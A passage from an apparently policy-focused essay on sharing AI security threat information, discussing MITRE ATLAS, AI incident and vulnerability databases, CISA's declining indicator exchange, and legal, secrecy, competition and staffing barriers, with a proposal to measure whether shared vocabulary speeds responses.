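The case for a common vocabulary is strongest for automated exchange, because software cannot match records unless their fields have agreed meanings. Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS more suitable for threat intelligence feeds than general guidance because companies can integrate it directly. This is a reasonable technical judgement, but it is not based on a count of the attacks such a feed has stopped.

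The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. Editors can classify each incident under several taxonomies, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that these optional fields were filled in inconsistently and that most reports had none. Basic fields, such as the date, the deployer and the people harmed, were almost always complete.

Another public collection, the AI Vulnerability Database, has a detailed taxonomy that sorts problems by their effects and by six stages of development. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports in it. The comparison with the first database is rough, because that one can draw on news coverage while this one needs technical submissions. But a detailed taxonomy is evidently not enough to attract contributions.

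Experience in conventional cybersecurity also suggests that a common format is not enough to keep organizations sharing threat information. CISA has run an automated system for exchanging threat indicators in a standard format since 2016. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because an important federal contributor had stopped sending them over security concerns.

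The other obstacles have more direct effects:

- **Liability.** A lawyer can stop a report altogether, and the law that would reassure the lawyer has already lapsed once.
- **Secrecy.** Under the June order, the government assesses the cyber capabilities of AI models through a classified process and shares the results with developers "as appropriate". An insurer's security team would probably never see them.
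- **Competition.** An AI company that admits a weakness may lose customers to a rival that has the same weakness and keeps quiet. The 2015 Act removes the antitrust risk of talking to that rival but provides no reason to do so.
- **Staff.** CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. Reports still need people to check them, and a well-labelled report can wait in a queue as long as a badly labelled one.

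Better vocabulary could ease some of these problems. A precise legal definition of an AI threat indicator might shorten the six days with the insurer's lawyers, but Congress would have to amend the Act. Consistent fields would let a smaller staff process more reports, but only once companies are sending them.

CISA, MITRE and the Frontier Model Forum all have reasons to believe that shared terms improve coordination, but none appears to have published a measurement of the benefit. They could start with dates they probably already have: when a company noticed an attack, when it sent a report, when others received it and when the first of them acted. If reports that cited an ATLAS technique led to action sooner than similar reports that didn't, that would be evidence that the shared terms help. If most of the delay came before anyone sent the report, the money would be better spent on legal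 protection.
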